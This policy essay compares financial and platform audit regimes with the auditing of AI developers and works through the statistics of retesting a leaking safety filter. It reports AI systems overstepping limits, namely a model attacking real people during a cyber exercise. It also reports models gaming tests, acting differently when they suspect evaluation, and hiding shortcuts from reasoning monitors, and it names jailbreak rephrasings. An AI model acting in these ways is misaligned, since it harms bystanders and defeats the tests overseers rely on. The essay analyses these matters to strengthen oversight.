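
US rules on company accounts tend toward the opposite approach from the April memo. A listed company must report any material weakness, meaning a flaw in its financial controls that creates a reasonable possibility that a significant error in the accounts will go uncaught. It cannot call its controls effective if such a weakness remains at the end of the year. When it replaces a faulty control, the new one must have been in effect long enough for the auditor to test its design and operation.

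Suppose a company finds in November that nobody reviews its quarter-end accounts, and introduces a review in December. If its financial year ends on 31 December, the auditor can see the review happen at most once. An auditor who wants to see it work twice must wait until spring, so the company may have to report the weakness for the whole year even though the review is already in place. This frustrates managers, but investors learn that the remedy is new. A company that doesn't want to wait for the next annual audit can ask its auditor for a separate report on whether the weakness still exists.

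The other rule applies to the auditors. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, it must keep its criticisms of a firm's quality control out of the published inspection report. If the firm deals with them to the PCAOB's satisfaction within 12 months, they stay confidential for good. If not, the PCAOB publishes them, although the firm can first ask the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, to review the decision. Publication can come well after the 12 months are up. In 2011, for example, the PCAOB published criticisms of Deloitte from a 2008 inspection report.

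The rule works without a fine or a new investigation, because the consequence of doing nothing is set in advance. It also puts the burden on the firm, which has to satisfy the PCAOB before the deadline. But outsiders never see the criticisms that the PCAOB accepts as fixed, so they can't tell whether it was too easily satisfied. The firm's clients also rely on it for at least a year without knowing about its faults.

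### Applying this to a developer that keeps changing its models

An AI developer may release a new version every few weeks, so requiring a fix to hold for six months in a single version makes little sense, because that version may be out of use by then. Counting releases is more useful. In the filter case, the deeper cause suggested earlier was that the company ships new versions of the filter without testing them. If it starts testing every version before release and releases every three weeks, an auditor can see the test operate three times in about nine weeks, which is quicker than at the bank, with its quarterly refresh.

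This suggests two findings with different conditions for closure. The auditor can close the finding on a particular leak once the current version passes a fresh test. The finding on untested releases should stay open until the new procedure has worked on several releases in a row, including at least one with a big change to the model, because small updates may not test the procedure much.

Three clean releases are still weak evidence. If the procedure would let the leak back in on one release in five, the developer would have about an even chance (51%) of three clean releases. Over ten releases the chance falls to 11%, but that takes 30 weeks. Waiting a little longer won't remove this uncertainty, so it is better to close the finding after a few releases, on condition that the developer keeps running the test on each release and reports any failure. A failure should reopen the old finding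 automatically. Under the Federal Reserve's approach, the examiner would have to justify a new finding against a higher threshold, and the developer would have an incentive to argue that the relapse was too small to meet it.

The Federal Reserve can close findings early because its examiners will return whether or not the bank agrees. A developer's auditor may have no right to return, and early closure would then be final. The sensible alternative is to make the closure expire. The auditor would record which version the closure covers, and the finding would reopen if the developer replaced that version without repeating the test.

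Before anyone relied on a developer's internal audit function, if it has one, an outsider would need to have assessed that function recently. Three years may pass between reviews of a bank's internal audit. Silicon Valley Bank outgrew its internal audit in less time than that, and a developer with a release every three weeks would make about 52 releases in three years.

The two-stage method carries over well to AI. In the last section's example, the developer could switch off long conversations on weapons topics while it repaired the filter, which missed requests spread over several messages. It could restore them once an independent tester had tried and failed to get past the repaired filter. The finding would stay open until the repair had held up through the next few releases. The developer would get its feature back without having to claim that the problem was solved, and the auditor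 would still have a reason to check again.

The PCAOB's 12-month deadline would need to be shorter for AI developers, since it could cover 17 releases. A deadline of 60 or 90 days, with the finding published if the developer misses it, would suit moderate faults. It would suit dangerous faults much less, because people could be exposed to them for the whole period without knowing. Somebody other than the developer would have to decide whether the fix was satisfactory. Otherwise, the developer could prevent publication by declaring that it had met the deadline.

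## How can a retest show that a fault in an AI model is gone?

An auditor who finds that a company has no plan for security incidents can later ask to see the plan. A fault in an AI model is harder to check, because it appears only some of the time, on some kinds of input and in some versions. While the fault was there, the leaking filter let through 6 of the auditor's 300 requests. Even if the developer had changed nothing, a retest with 30 new requests would have shown no leaks more than half the time.

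In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could break into a simulated network. In some runs the model went outside the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), this happened in nine of 43 runs. At that rate, with the model unchanged, a single rerun would have had about a 79% chance of showing nothing wrong, and ten reruns would all have been clean about one time in ten.

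Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, discusses an older Anthropic test that sampled five responses to each of 328 hostile prompts. Four prompts produced a response judged harmful, and one of those did so in only about half of the attempts. An auditor who resends a request only once could therefore miss a fault that is still there.

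### How many fresh requests are enough?

Suppose the developer's repair did nothing and 2% of prohibited requests still get through. If a retest uses n fresh, independent requests, the chance that the filter stops all of them is 0.98^n, or (1 − p)^n for any leak rate p. That chance is 55% with 30 requests, 13% with 100, and about 0.2% with 300, the size of the original test.

A clean run of 100 is some evidence that a repair worked. A filter that leaks at exactly the published limit of 0.5% would pass 61% of the time, between four and five times as often as the unrepaired one. But a useless repair would pass one time in eight, which is too great a risk for closing an important finding.

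To show that the rate is below 0.5%, the auditor can start by assuming that it is exactly 0.5% and ask how many clean requests would make that assumption hard to believe. By convention, "hard to believe" means a chance of 5% or less:

(1 − 0.005)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.995, so the test needs at least 598 requests. A filter worse than the limit would be even less likely to pass. Here, 95% confidence means that a filter that breaches the limit would pass the test at most one time in 20. It does not mean that this filter has a 95% chance of being sound, which also depends on how likely the repair was to work in the first place.

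If the auditor wants to allow one failure, the chance of exactly one leak has to go into the sum:

(0.995)^n + n × 0.005 × (0.995)^(n−1) ≤ 0.05

The smallest n that satisfies this is 947, or about 950.

If n tests produce no failures, the highest failure rate that is still plausible is about 3 divided by n. This is because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and, for a small failure rate p, the logarithm of (1 − p) is close to −p, so np has to be about 3. The limit is 10% after 30 clean requests, 1% after 300 and 0.5% after 600. Drug researchers have used this "rule of three" for decades to estimate the highest plausible risk of a side effect that nobody in a trial has had, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes it as a regulatory requirement. Software researchers use the same arithmetic. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation* (2026)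 tested a system that turns plain-language descriptions into engineering models. The system had no failures in 604 cases, so the paper puts its failure rate below about 0.5% for cases like those it tested.

| Leak rate the auditor wants to rule out | Fresh requests needed, no leaks | Fresh requests needed, one leak allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% or more | 150 | 240 |
| 1% or more | 300 | 470 |
| 0.5% or more | 600 | 950 |
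| 0.1% or more | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 0.01% or more | 30,000 | 47,000 |

Kaur found that seven of eight widely used sets of test prompts, the largest with 2,100, are big enough to rule out a failure rate of 1%, but none is big enough to rule out one in 1,000. If the filter blocks help with weapons, even one in 1,000 may be far too high, and Kaur argues that for the rarest harms no affordable set of prompts is large enough. The auditor then needs a different kind of evidence or a more sensitive test.

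Skilled attackers can provide a more informative test. Kaur gives the hypothetical example of a campaign that breaks 90% of faulty systems and 10% of sound ones. If such a campaign fails, the odds that the system is sound rise ninefold, and a second, independent failure raises them 81-fold in total. If the same attackers could also break 85% of sound systems, their failure would raise the odds by only half. Kaur also warns that an expert who sends 100 messages, adjusting each one after seeing the last answer, has run one trial, not 100.

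### A good filter can fail the test

A filter can fail the 600-request test even after a good repair. If the repair has cut the leak rate to 0.1%, a fifth of the limit, the filter will still leak at least once, and so fail, in 45% of such tests. Testing 950 requests and allowing one leak cuts the risk of failure to about 25%. Testing about 1,550 requests and allowing three leaks cuts it to about 7%, while a filter at the limit still passes only 5% of the time. A developer that is confident in its repair should therefore prefer the larger test.

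The auditor and the developer have to agree on the test's size and pass mark before anyone sees a result. Suppose they require no leaks in 600 requests, but one request leaks, and the developer asks to add 350 more and allow one leak in the total of 950. Either rule alone would pass a filter at the limit about 5% of the time, but switching rules after the first result raises that to about 7.5%. Repeating small tests is much worse. An unrepaired filter that leaks 2% of requests has about an even chance of passing at least one of five 100-request tests that allow no leaks, so the auditor should also record every failed attempt.

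*AusClinBench* (2026), which tests language models against Australian clinical policy, found in its first version that the best models measurably failed. The researchers later raised the pass mark from 90% to 95% after seeing results, and in a newer version the leading model answered 127 of 137 questions correctly. That is 92.7%, with a plausible range from 87.1% to 96.0%, which includes both pass marks, so the verdict became "undecided". The paper acknowledges that its rule sets no maximum number of questions, so checking the result repeatedly as questions are added makes errors more likely. Auditors should also have an "undecided" verdict, because otherwise they have to pass or fail a model even when the test is too small to show which is right.

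### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The figure of 600 assumes that the requests are independent. If an auditor writes 25 wordings of each of 24 themes, a filter that recognises one wording will probably recognise most of the others on that theme. Kaur borrows a correction from survey research, which divides the number of requests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wordings per theme and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 wordings and a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 600 requests then count as about 176 independent ones, and a run with no failures rules out only failure rates above about 1.7%. Kaur calls the correction approximate, but an auditor who uses a language model to turn a few dozen ideas into 600 requests should not claim the full 600.

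The requests also have to come from the right population. Kaur compared two well-known sets of hostile prompts with 9,089 real messages to chatbots and found that the hostile prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. Most people don't send hostile requests, so this difference is expected, and Kaur points out that it doesn't show how close the prompts are to real attacks. In the filter case, the right population is the kind of traffic the published limit covers, so the auditor cannot take requests from the filter's log, which lists only those it stopped.

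Finally, a retest works only if the grader recognises leaks. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the methods of detection were whenever a study reports no harm. Because 600 answers are a lot to read, auditors often use another language model as the grader. If that model detects only two-thirds of leaks, a clean run of 600 rules out true leak rates of 0.75% or more, rather than 0.5% or more. The auditor can measure the grader's detection rate by mixing in answers known to be prohibited and counting how many it finds.

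### When the developer has seen the test

The developer needs examples of the fault to repair it, and the auditor's six successful requests are the obvious ones to use. Once the developer has trained the filter on them, retesting with the same requests can't show how the filter handles others. The developer might also train it on all 300 requests, in good faith, because more examples generally make a better filter. The repair may work on other requests too, but only a retest with requests the developer has never seen can show that.

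A model may score better on a retest without having seen the questions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes research in which training a model on documents about how a test works was enough to raise its scores on safety tests. The model did not mention in its reasoning that it was taking a test. Because developers train models on large amounts of text from the web, an auditor who publishes a detailed account of the method could spoil the next test without releasing any questions. But outsiders need some account of the method to judge the audit. A reasonable compromise is to publish the types of request, the sample size and the pass mark, and keep the wording and the setting private.

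### A repair that covers one wording

Kaur distinguishes between a system that refuses particular phrasings and one that avoids the harm however people ask for it. Attackers have got past refusals by putting a request into the past tense, translating it, encoding it or turning it into role play. A developer can block all the story-based requests that the auditor found, yet the filter may still let through the same requests written as a film script.

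A large overall sample can still include too few requests of the type that got through. Suppose 600 fresh requests include only ten stories, and the filter still lets through one story in five. It would stop all ten about 11% of the time. To rule out a rate of one in 20 for stories alone, the auditor needs about 60 of them, all stopped. Three types of request got past the filter, so the auditor needs about 180 requests to cover the repaired types and the outstanding one, besides the general sample. Kaur also recommends reporting the difference between results on known kinds of attack and on kinds new to the developer. If the filter stops every story but only half of the film scripts, the developer has probably taught it to spot stories.

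### Models that recognise a test

A filter is usually a simple program that sorts requests, so it is unlikely to act differently because it is being tested, but the model behind it might. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it matters most for findings about a model's conduct, such as the one against Mythos 5.

After the July incident, AISI and Anthropic each investigated, and AISI summarised its work in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), includes 100 simulated scenarios resembling the incident. Mythos 5 reached the final stage of the misconduct in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5, all newer Claude models. If the finding had been "this developer's models attack outsiders during security exercises",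 these figures would look like an excellent retest result.

However, Mythos 5 suggested in only 2% of runs that its conduct might be under test, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. AISI says it "cannot confidently attribute" the improvement to better alignment. The models may have become more reliable at respecting limits, better at noticing when someone is checking, or both, and the figures don't show which.

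Anthropic had run its own replica of a different incident, in which Mythos 5 also attacked real systems during a test. In September it reported that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and that the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 each did so in roughly 30%. In AISI's scenarios, those two newer models misbehaved in 1% of runs or fewer. The scenarios and the definitions of misconduct differ, so a misconduct rate is of little use without a description of the test that produced it. An auditor might close the finding after seeing only AISI's figures, but would keep it open after seeing only Anthropic's.

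In Anthropic's replica, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated. Believing that a setting is simulated is different from believing that one's conduct is being tested, and it can have the opposite effect on the result. A model that thinks nothing is real may do things it would not do to real people, so the test overstates the danger. Järviniemi and colleagues nonetheless advise evaluators to treat bad conduct as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings are fake, because Mythos 5 had also described real people as fake. Misconduct in a simulation should therefore keep a finding open, while good conduct in a test that the model recognised should count for much less.

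A model's answers about its own rules are weak evidence that a fault has been repaired, and asking for them is no substitute for testing the model on the task. AISI's researchers replayed the original incident and added more and more evidence that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. When asked about it separately, Mythos 5 increasingly answered correctly that an attack would harm someone real and was out of bounds. When put back on the task, it attacked in every run, even with all the evidence in front of it. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

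*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* calls the evidence mixed on how much test awareness changes behaviour. One group found little effect when it inserted thoughts about being tested into the reasoning of several openly available models, while another found that such thoughts made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models on tasks from chat to robot control, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. This is only a correlation, and the most obviously dangerous tasks may also look the most like tests. In another episode, a model that suspected a test went ahead with a pour after reasoning that "the eval probably wants the pour done".

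Test awareness seems to be a growing problem, at least at Anthropic. A post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites the company's own report on Claude Mythos 5.2, in which test awareness shaped one of the model's choices in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus 5. According to the post, Anthropic gives little idea of which way the choices changed, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results for test awareness.

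An auditor also cannot rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained not to write about being tested. It could still pick up the clues to a test almost as well as before. UK AISI found in earlier work that, when asked, every model it tested could reliably tell the institute's test scenarios from real use.

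### When the sign disappears and the fault remains

A developer can also remove the sign that led the auditor to the fault. Google did something like this by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a high score without doing the task properly, such as by satisfying the checker instead of solving the problem.

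According to a passage from Google's full safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words connected with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, but features of the solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the mentions stayed about level, so the penalty is the likely cause.

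The experiment was one small training run and not part of any product, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other models, but its direction is what matters to an auditor. If the audit had found that the model openly planned shortcuts in its reasoning, and the retest had counted how often it did so, the count would have shown a large improvement while the fault was getting worse. The auditor should therefore measure the conduct itself, here by examining the solutions, and ask the developer whether its repair put any pressure on the evidence the auditor used to find the fault.

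The same could happen with the filter. If the auditor decides whether a request got through by looking for particular words in the answer, the developer might train the model to avoid those words.

### The version that people actually use

A test covers one version of a model in one configuration, which may not be what customers get. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. Government institutes often test models at that stage, when there is still time to repair them, but the developer may continue training afterwards. The July exercise with Mythos 5 ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released models. Leaving them out was the right way to learn what the model would do, but the results do not show what would happen in the product.

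A change outside the model can matter just as much. Without changing the filter, the developer might give the chatbot a longer memory, so that people can spread a request over 30 messages instead of five. Or the developer might switch the filter off for a group of business customers. The record of a retest should therefore include its date, the versions of the model and the filter, the developer's standing instructions to the model, the tools it could use, any safeguards that were off, and the settings that control randomness. If a model graded the answers, the record should also include its version, since a new grader can change the result even if the filter stays the same.

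### Keeping tests back

The simplest protection against a developer that trains on the test is to hold back part of the test. The auditor might write 1,500 requests at the start, use 300 for the first test, give the developer the ones that got through, and keep the rest secret for retests. Kaur proposes that independent bodies keep such collections under controlled access. Testing still exposes the requests it uses, because the developer can usually see what arrives on its servers. The contract should therefore forbid training on the auditor's traffic, and the auditor should retire requests after use. For a dangerous topic, the developer could let the auditor run the test on a machine that keeps no logs.

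Anthropic's investigation includes a partial example of such a retest. The company tested its models for biased reasoning, the habit of reading evidence in whatever way allows the task to continue, using an evaluation held out of training. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 had the lowest rates, and more training on good conduct reduced the rate further. This is better evidence than a score on the training material, although the company wrote the test, ran it and chose to publish it. Anthropic had seen milder forms of the fault in earlier models, but its audits before release did not reveal how severe it could be. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted bounds.

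The auditor should also send the same fresh requests to the old version of the filter. If the old filter stops all of them, the fresh requests were easier than the first set, and a clean result from the new filter is weak evidence that the repair worked. If the old filter again lets through about 2% and the new one lets through none, the auditor has good reason to think that the repair made the difference. Developers should keep the faulty version available until the finding closes.

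When a model's conduct depends on whether it recognises a test, the best available approach is to make the test look like ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, had much more trouble recognising simulated deployments than traditional handmade tests. An auditor can also compare how often the model mentions being tested in the evaluation and in real traffic, as the developer did in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A large gap is a reason to distrust a clean result, but a small one is only mildly reassuring because, as the same report notes, a model can be aware of a test without saying so. Anthropic calls building tests that represent real use an open research problem, so for now an auditor should not close a serious finding about conduct on test results alone. Samples of the model's work after release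 are useful additional evidence because the model is less likely to mistake that work for a test.

### When a closed finding should reopen

If a closure expires whenever a new version is released untested, the developer has to test every release to keep the finding closed. But running the full 600 requests on each release and reopening the finding at the first leak would work badly. A filter with a true leak rate of 0.1% would fail almost half of these tests, and the developer would soon dismiss reopened findings as chance results.

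A smaller test is enough to show that the fault may have returned. Suppose the developer sends 300 fresh requests through each new version, and the finding reopens if three or more get through the filter. If the leak rate has gone back to 2%, this catches it 94% of the time. If the rate is still 0.1%, the finding reopens by mistake about once in 280 releases, or once in 16 years for a developer that releases every three weeks. The test often misses a slow decline. If the rate has risen to 0.6%, the finding would reopen in only about a quarter of releases. The auditor should also add up the results of the last five releases. Out of 1,500 requests, a filter at 0.6% would let through about nine, compared with one or two at 0.1%.

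*AgentAssay* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for testing AI agents after a change, under which a version passes only if the whole plausible range for its success rate is above the threshold. This is the right standard for closing a finding, because the auditor needs proof that the fault is gone. Some sign that the fault has come back should be enough to reopen the finding.

| Event after closure | What should follow |
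|---|---|
| The developer releases a new model or filter and tests it | The finding stays closed unless the alarm goes off |
| The developer releases one without testing it | The finding reopens until a test is done |
| A user or researcher reports a leak of the kind the finding described | The auditor tries to reproduce it, and reopens the finding if it works |
| The held-back requests turn up in training data | The last clean result no longer counts, and the auditor repeats the test with new requests |
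| The model starts to mention tests far more often during retests than in real use | The result becomes undecided until the auditor has a more realistic test |

The threshold of three leaks suits a filter against insults, where a few failures are tolerable and the published limit already allows for them. For help with weapons, one confirmed leak should be enough to reopen the finding. This will cause more false alarms, but the developer then faces only an investigation and perhaps a delayed release, which are minor compared with the harm a real leak could do.

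## How have findings been closed in the European Union's audits of large platforms?

The rules suggested so far for closing and reopening a finding work only if somebody keeps a record of it. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year and publish the findings with their responses. Bank supervisors would keep both confidential. But the DSA does not give anyone the job of declaring a finding closed.

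The Digital Services Act governs how online services handle illegal content and other risks to their users. Its strictest rules, including the audits, apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated them.

### What a platform must do after a finding

Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces Article 37 of the Act, under which the platform pays for its own audit. The auditor must not have sold the platform related services in the 12 months before the audit, must not audit it for more than ten years in a row, and must not accept a fee that depends on the result. These rules do not stop a platform from replacing an auditor after a bad report.

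The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires auditors to reach a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" for each legal obligation. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. For any conclusion, auditors need a "reasonable level of assurance", which the Commission defines as high but not absolute. An auditor who can't reach that level must explain why. An auditor who finds a breach recommends specific measures and a timeframe.

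The platform then has one month to adopt an audit implementation report setting out what it will do. If it rejects a recommendation, it must give its reasons and describe any alternative measures it has taken, so a platform that has taken none can write "not applicable".

Platforms send these reports to the Commission and to a national regulator. They must also publish them within three months of receiving the audit report, according to the European Commission's *Q&A on risk assessment reports, audit reports and audit implementation reports*. A platform may remove confidential or dangerous details but must justify each cut, and the Commission may treat unjustified cuts as a breach of the Act.

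### Nobody declares a finding closed

In its Q&A, the European Commission describes the implementation report as the platform's "reactions" to the auditor's recommendations. Neither Article 37 nor the Delegated Regulation requires the auditor to approve those reactions, or the Commission to accept or reject them. The contract between platform and auditor must include a procedure for settling disputes, but the two parties write that procedure themselves, and it covers only disputes that arise from carrying out the audit.

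The next year's audit comes closest to closing a finding. Each audit starts where the previous one ended and covers the same obligations, so a fault that persists should lead to another negative conclusion, and a positive conclusion in effect closes the finding. The new auditor must also check whether the platform complied with Article 37 after the previous audit. This is a weak check on refusals because the platform only has to take "due account" of the recommendations and justify the ones it rejects. A well-argued refusal can therefore satisfy Article 37 while the fault remains.

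The Commission treats audits as one of several sources of information for its supervision. It "can take the audit results into account", according to the summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, but it has no duty to reply when a platform refuses a recommendation. It can open its own investigation and impose a fine based on its own findings. A platform that refuses therefore faces no automatic consequence, unlike the Pentagon contractor that loses its conditional status after 180 days.

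### Google's 18 remedied findings

Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) covers Google Search, YouTube, Google Maps, Google Play and Google Shopping. Its auditor, EY, audited 352 obligations across the five services for the year from 1 June 2024 to 31 May 2025 and reached a negative conclusion on 21. Google says it has already remedied 18 of the 21.

Google fixed 11 of those 18 during the audit, and EY assessed the repairs. For the other seven, the evidence is Google's own account of what it did afterwards, or of changes that EY had not tested. Google doesn't list the seven, but its report describes ten negative findings in detail and presents three of them as work still to be done, so the seven must be the rest.

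| Negative findings | Number | Repair, according to Google | Outside test of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed during the audit | 11 | Various; nine date from the first audit, in 2024 | Yes, by EY |
| No information on how to challenge a decision (Maps, Play, Shopping) | 3 | New internal guidelines and better quality checks, by the end of August 2025 | None reported |
| Late handling of a priority notice (Maps, Play, Shopping) | 3 | Software fix in July 2025, with a review of the process to follow | None reported |
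| Late handling of priority notices (YouTube) | 1 | New internal guidance in March 2025 | None; EY did not test it |
| Missing summary or translations of terms (Shopping, Maps, YouTube) | 3 | Planned, with a deadline of 28 February 2026 | Not yet due |

Trusted flaggers are organisations whose reports of illegal content platforms must handle first. EY found that three out of ten such reports on YouTube had not received priority and a prompt decision. YouTube told EY that it had improved its process in March 2025, so EY set no deadline for the repair, although it had not tested the new process. The Commission's template lets a platform explain why its measure achieves compliance if this isn't obvious, but Google wrote "N/A", so the only evidence for the repair is the company's own statement.

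The same type of finding at Maps, Play and Shopping seems to come from a single late notice that EY counted against all three services. One software fix therefore accounts for three of the 18 remedies. EY had asked for more than that fix, recommending that the services improve their processes or policies for such notices. Google replied that they would review the process and make changes "to the extent necessary and appropriate". It counts the recommendation as implemented, although that review had not yet taken place.

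The record is better for a finding about Google Maps. For most of the year, one set of its terms was available in only three of the EU's 24 official languages. Google published the rest on 28 April 2025, and EY tested the new versions and found that they complied from then on. Another set of terms was still missing in two languages, so EY kept the finding open for that set. The finding was therefore partly closed, and EY decided where to split it.

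EY found that 23 of YouTube's 33 sets of terms were not available in two official languages. Google said it would assess those terms and that any remedy might include "updates to operational benchmarks". A platform's benchmarks are the measures it uses to judge its own compliance, and under the Commission's rules auditors base their criteria on them. If a platform meets its own benchmark but the auditor thinks the benchmark is poor, the right conclusion is "positive with comments". A platform could therefore try to turn a negative conclusion into a milder one by lowering the benchmark, just as the filter's developer could raise its limit from 0.5% to 3%. This would be harder with translations, which the Act itself requires, than with vaguer duties such as reducing risks. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), by the DSA Observatory, a research group at the University of Amsterdam,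 counts the platforms' own benchmarks among the few useful disclosures in the first audits. Publishing them at least allows readers to notice when one changes.

### Two failures out of 30

When Google rejects someone's report of illegal content, it must tell them how to challenge the decision. EY sampled 30 cases at Maps, Play and Shopping and found two in which Google had not done so. EY's threshold for a negative conclusion was an error rate above 5%, so the services failed with two errors (6.7%) but would have passed with one (3.3%).

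Google blamed human error, refreshed its guidelines and improved its quality checks. Suppose EY samples another 30 cases and finds no errors. By the same reasoning as for the filter, the highest plausible error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%, nearly twice the threshold. EY would need 59 clean cases to rule out a rate of 5%. If the repair did nothing and the true error rate is 6.7%, a sample of 30 would still pass by luck, with no more than one error, about 40% of the time.

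A sample of 30 may be reasonable for an auditor who has hundreds of obligations to check, but the Commission requires auditors to justify their sample sizes. The sample size that led to a negative conclusion last year should not be the default for checking the repair, because the auditor already knows where the fault was and can test that area more thoroughly.

The other half of EY's threshold is much stricter, since a control must have worked for at least 95% of the examined period, which allows a gap of only 18 days in a year. If EY keeps this threshold and the next period begins on 1 June 2025, the repairs that Google finished at the end of August will have missed the first three months, and the finding could be negative again even if they work perfectly. YouTube's March 2025 change would have been in place for the whole period.

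This explains why nine of the 11 findings that EY saw repaired date from the first audit. Google fixed them partway through the second year and still received negative conclusions for that year. A finding from August 2024 could therefore get a clean conclusion in August 2026 at the earliest. Google understandably objects to receiving negative findings for problems it has already solved, but the rule makes a platform show that a repair has lasted. The Federal Reserve has told its examiners not to test for that. Readers need to see the date of the repair next to the negative conclusion, and the Commission requires auditors to record when a breach lasted for only part of the period.

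Google has a better case against the overall opinion, which was negative for all five services. Nearly all of the 2024 reports contained negative conclusions, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026), an article by staff of the audit firm KPMG, so the overall opinion hardly distinguishes one platform from another. Google's preferred figure, compliance with 94% of its obligations, is no more helpful, because it counts a missing translation the same as a failure to protect children.

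EY also recommended that Google keep better track of target and actual dates for the "implementation, validation and closure" of its risk mitigations. Google said it would evaluate potential improvements. Without a record of when it validated a repair, a company will struggle to prove the repair to others.

### X's refusals and its change of auditor

X, formerly Twitter, hired the consultancy FTI Consulting for its first audit, which covered the year to 23 August 2024. In a DSA Observatory review of the first 19 audits, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert found that only FTI had reached negative conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. Systemic risks are large-scale harms that a service can cause or worsen, such as damage to elections or to children's health.

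FTI concluded that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, moderation, advertising and use of data affected these risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data, but did not produce it. FTI also objected that X had counted its policy of leaving borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people only as a safeguard, although leaving such posts up can also create risk.

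X responded to the findings in its *Audit Implementation Report*. X accepted some of them and fixed a fault in its contact pages within weeks. FTI had asked for the relevant options to appear on the pages for every EU member state's language. X listed pages in seven languages and wrote that compliance was "immediately observable".

On another finding, X proposed a different remedy from the one FTI recommended. FTI had given X a negative conclusion because X's transparency report did not break complaints down by reason, and had recommended replacing a free-text field with multiple-choice options. X replied that its systems already stored the reasons and that it would include them in the next report. That might well serve the same purpose, but nobody had the job of deciding whether it did.

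X refused other recommendations. FTI found too little evidence that X enforced its rules objectively, because accounts with many followers or certain checkmarks had privileges. It rated X "positive with comments" and recommended processes that would treat all accounts consistently. X answered that context matters, that posts from widely followed accounts spread further and so need priority, and that paying users must follow the same rules as everyone else. X wrote "Not applicable" under alternative measures.

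X also refused to carry out the recommendations on systemic risk. According to Albert, it cited the Commission's ongoing investigation, uncertainty about what the law requires, and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. These reasons have some merit, because the duties are new and open-ended and the Commission may set a different standard. But X could have produced the missing assessment, or written one, without waiting for the Commission.

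For its second audit, X replaced FTI with the accounting firm BDO. Of the 19 services that have published two rounds of reports, only X and the online marketplace AliExpress changed auditors. BDO reached no conclusion on ten provisions that the Commission was investigating, including the main ones on systemic risk. X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2025) lists 14 other provisions on which BDO's conclusion was "positive with comments". For these, BDO checked only the design of X's procedures, because it found no case in the ten months it examined where X had needed to use them. One of the 14 is the duty to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. If no user triggered that duty in ten months, X must set a very high threshold for it.

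BDO made no recommendations, so X had nothing to implement or refuse, and most of its second report consists of the words "Not applicable". BDO did not say whether the faults behind FTI's findings on systemic risk were still there. The finding on unequal enforcement also disappeared. The provision concerned is on neither of the two lists, and BDO reached no negative conclusions, so it apparently judged that X complied. Outsiders can't tell whether X had changed its practice or BDO judged the same practice more leniently. They could have told if BDO had used separate labels for a successful repair and a successful objection, as the NTSB does.

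Albert thinks X chose an auditor that it could expect to withhold its opinion. X's second report does not explain the change, so this motive is a guess. There can be good reasons for changing auditors, and some EU rules on other kinds of audit require it periodically to protect independence. But whatever X's motive, the auditor that made the findings was no longer there to follow them up. At present, a new auditor has to consider previous audits mainly when estimating where the risks lie. A better rule would require the new auditor to say, for every finding its predecessor left unresolved, whether the fault remains.

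### Should auditors stay silent during an investigation?

BDO attributed its silence to the Commission's investigation, which indicated that X might be in breach. BDO had not seen enough of the case documents or the Commission's criteria to identify all the risks and design its tests. It described this as a circumstance beyond X's control.

BDO was following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry body to which EY, Deloitte and KPMG also belong. According to Albert, the group advises auditors in many cases to reach no conclusion on an obligation that the Commission is already investigating, because the Commission may have important evidence that they have not seen. For this reason, auditors in the first round issued disclaimers on systemic risk for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Albert says the auditors also fear legal or professional trouble if the Commission later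 contradicts them, though they do not state this motive.

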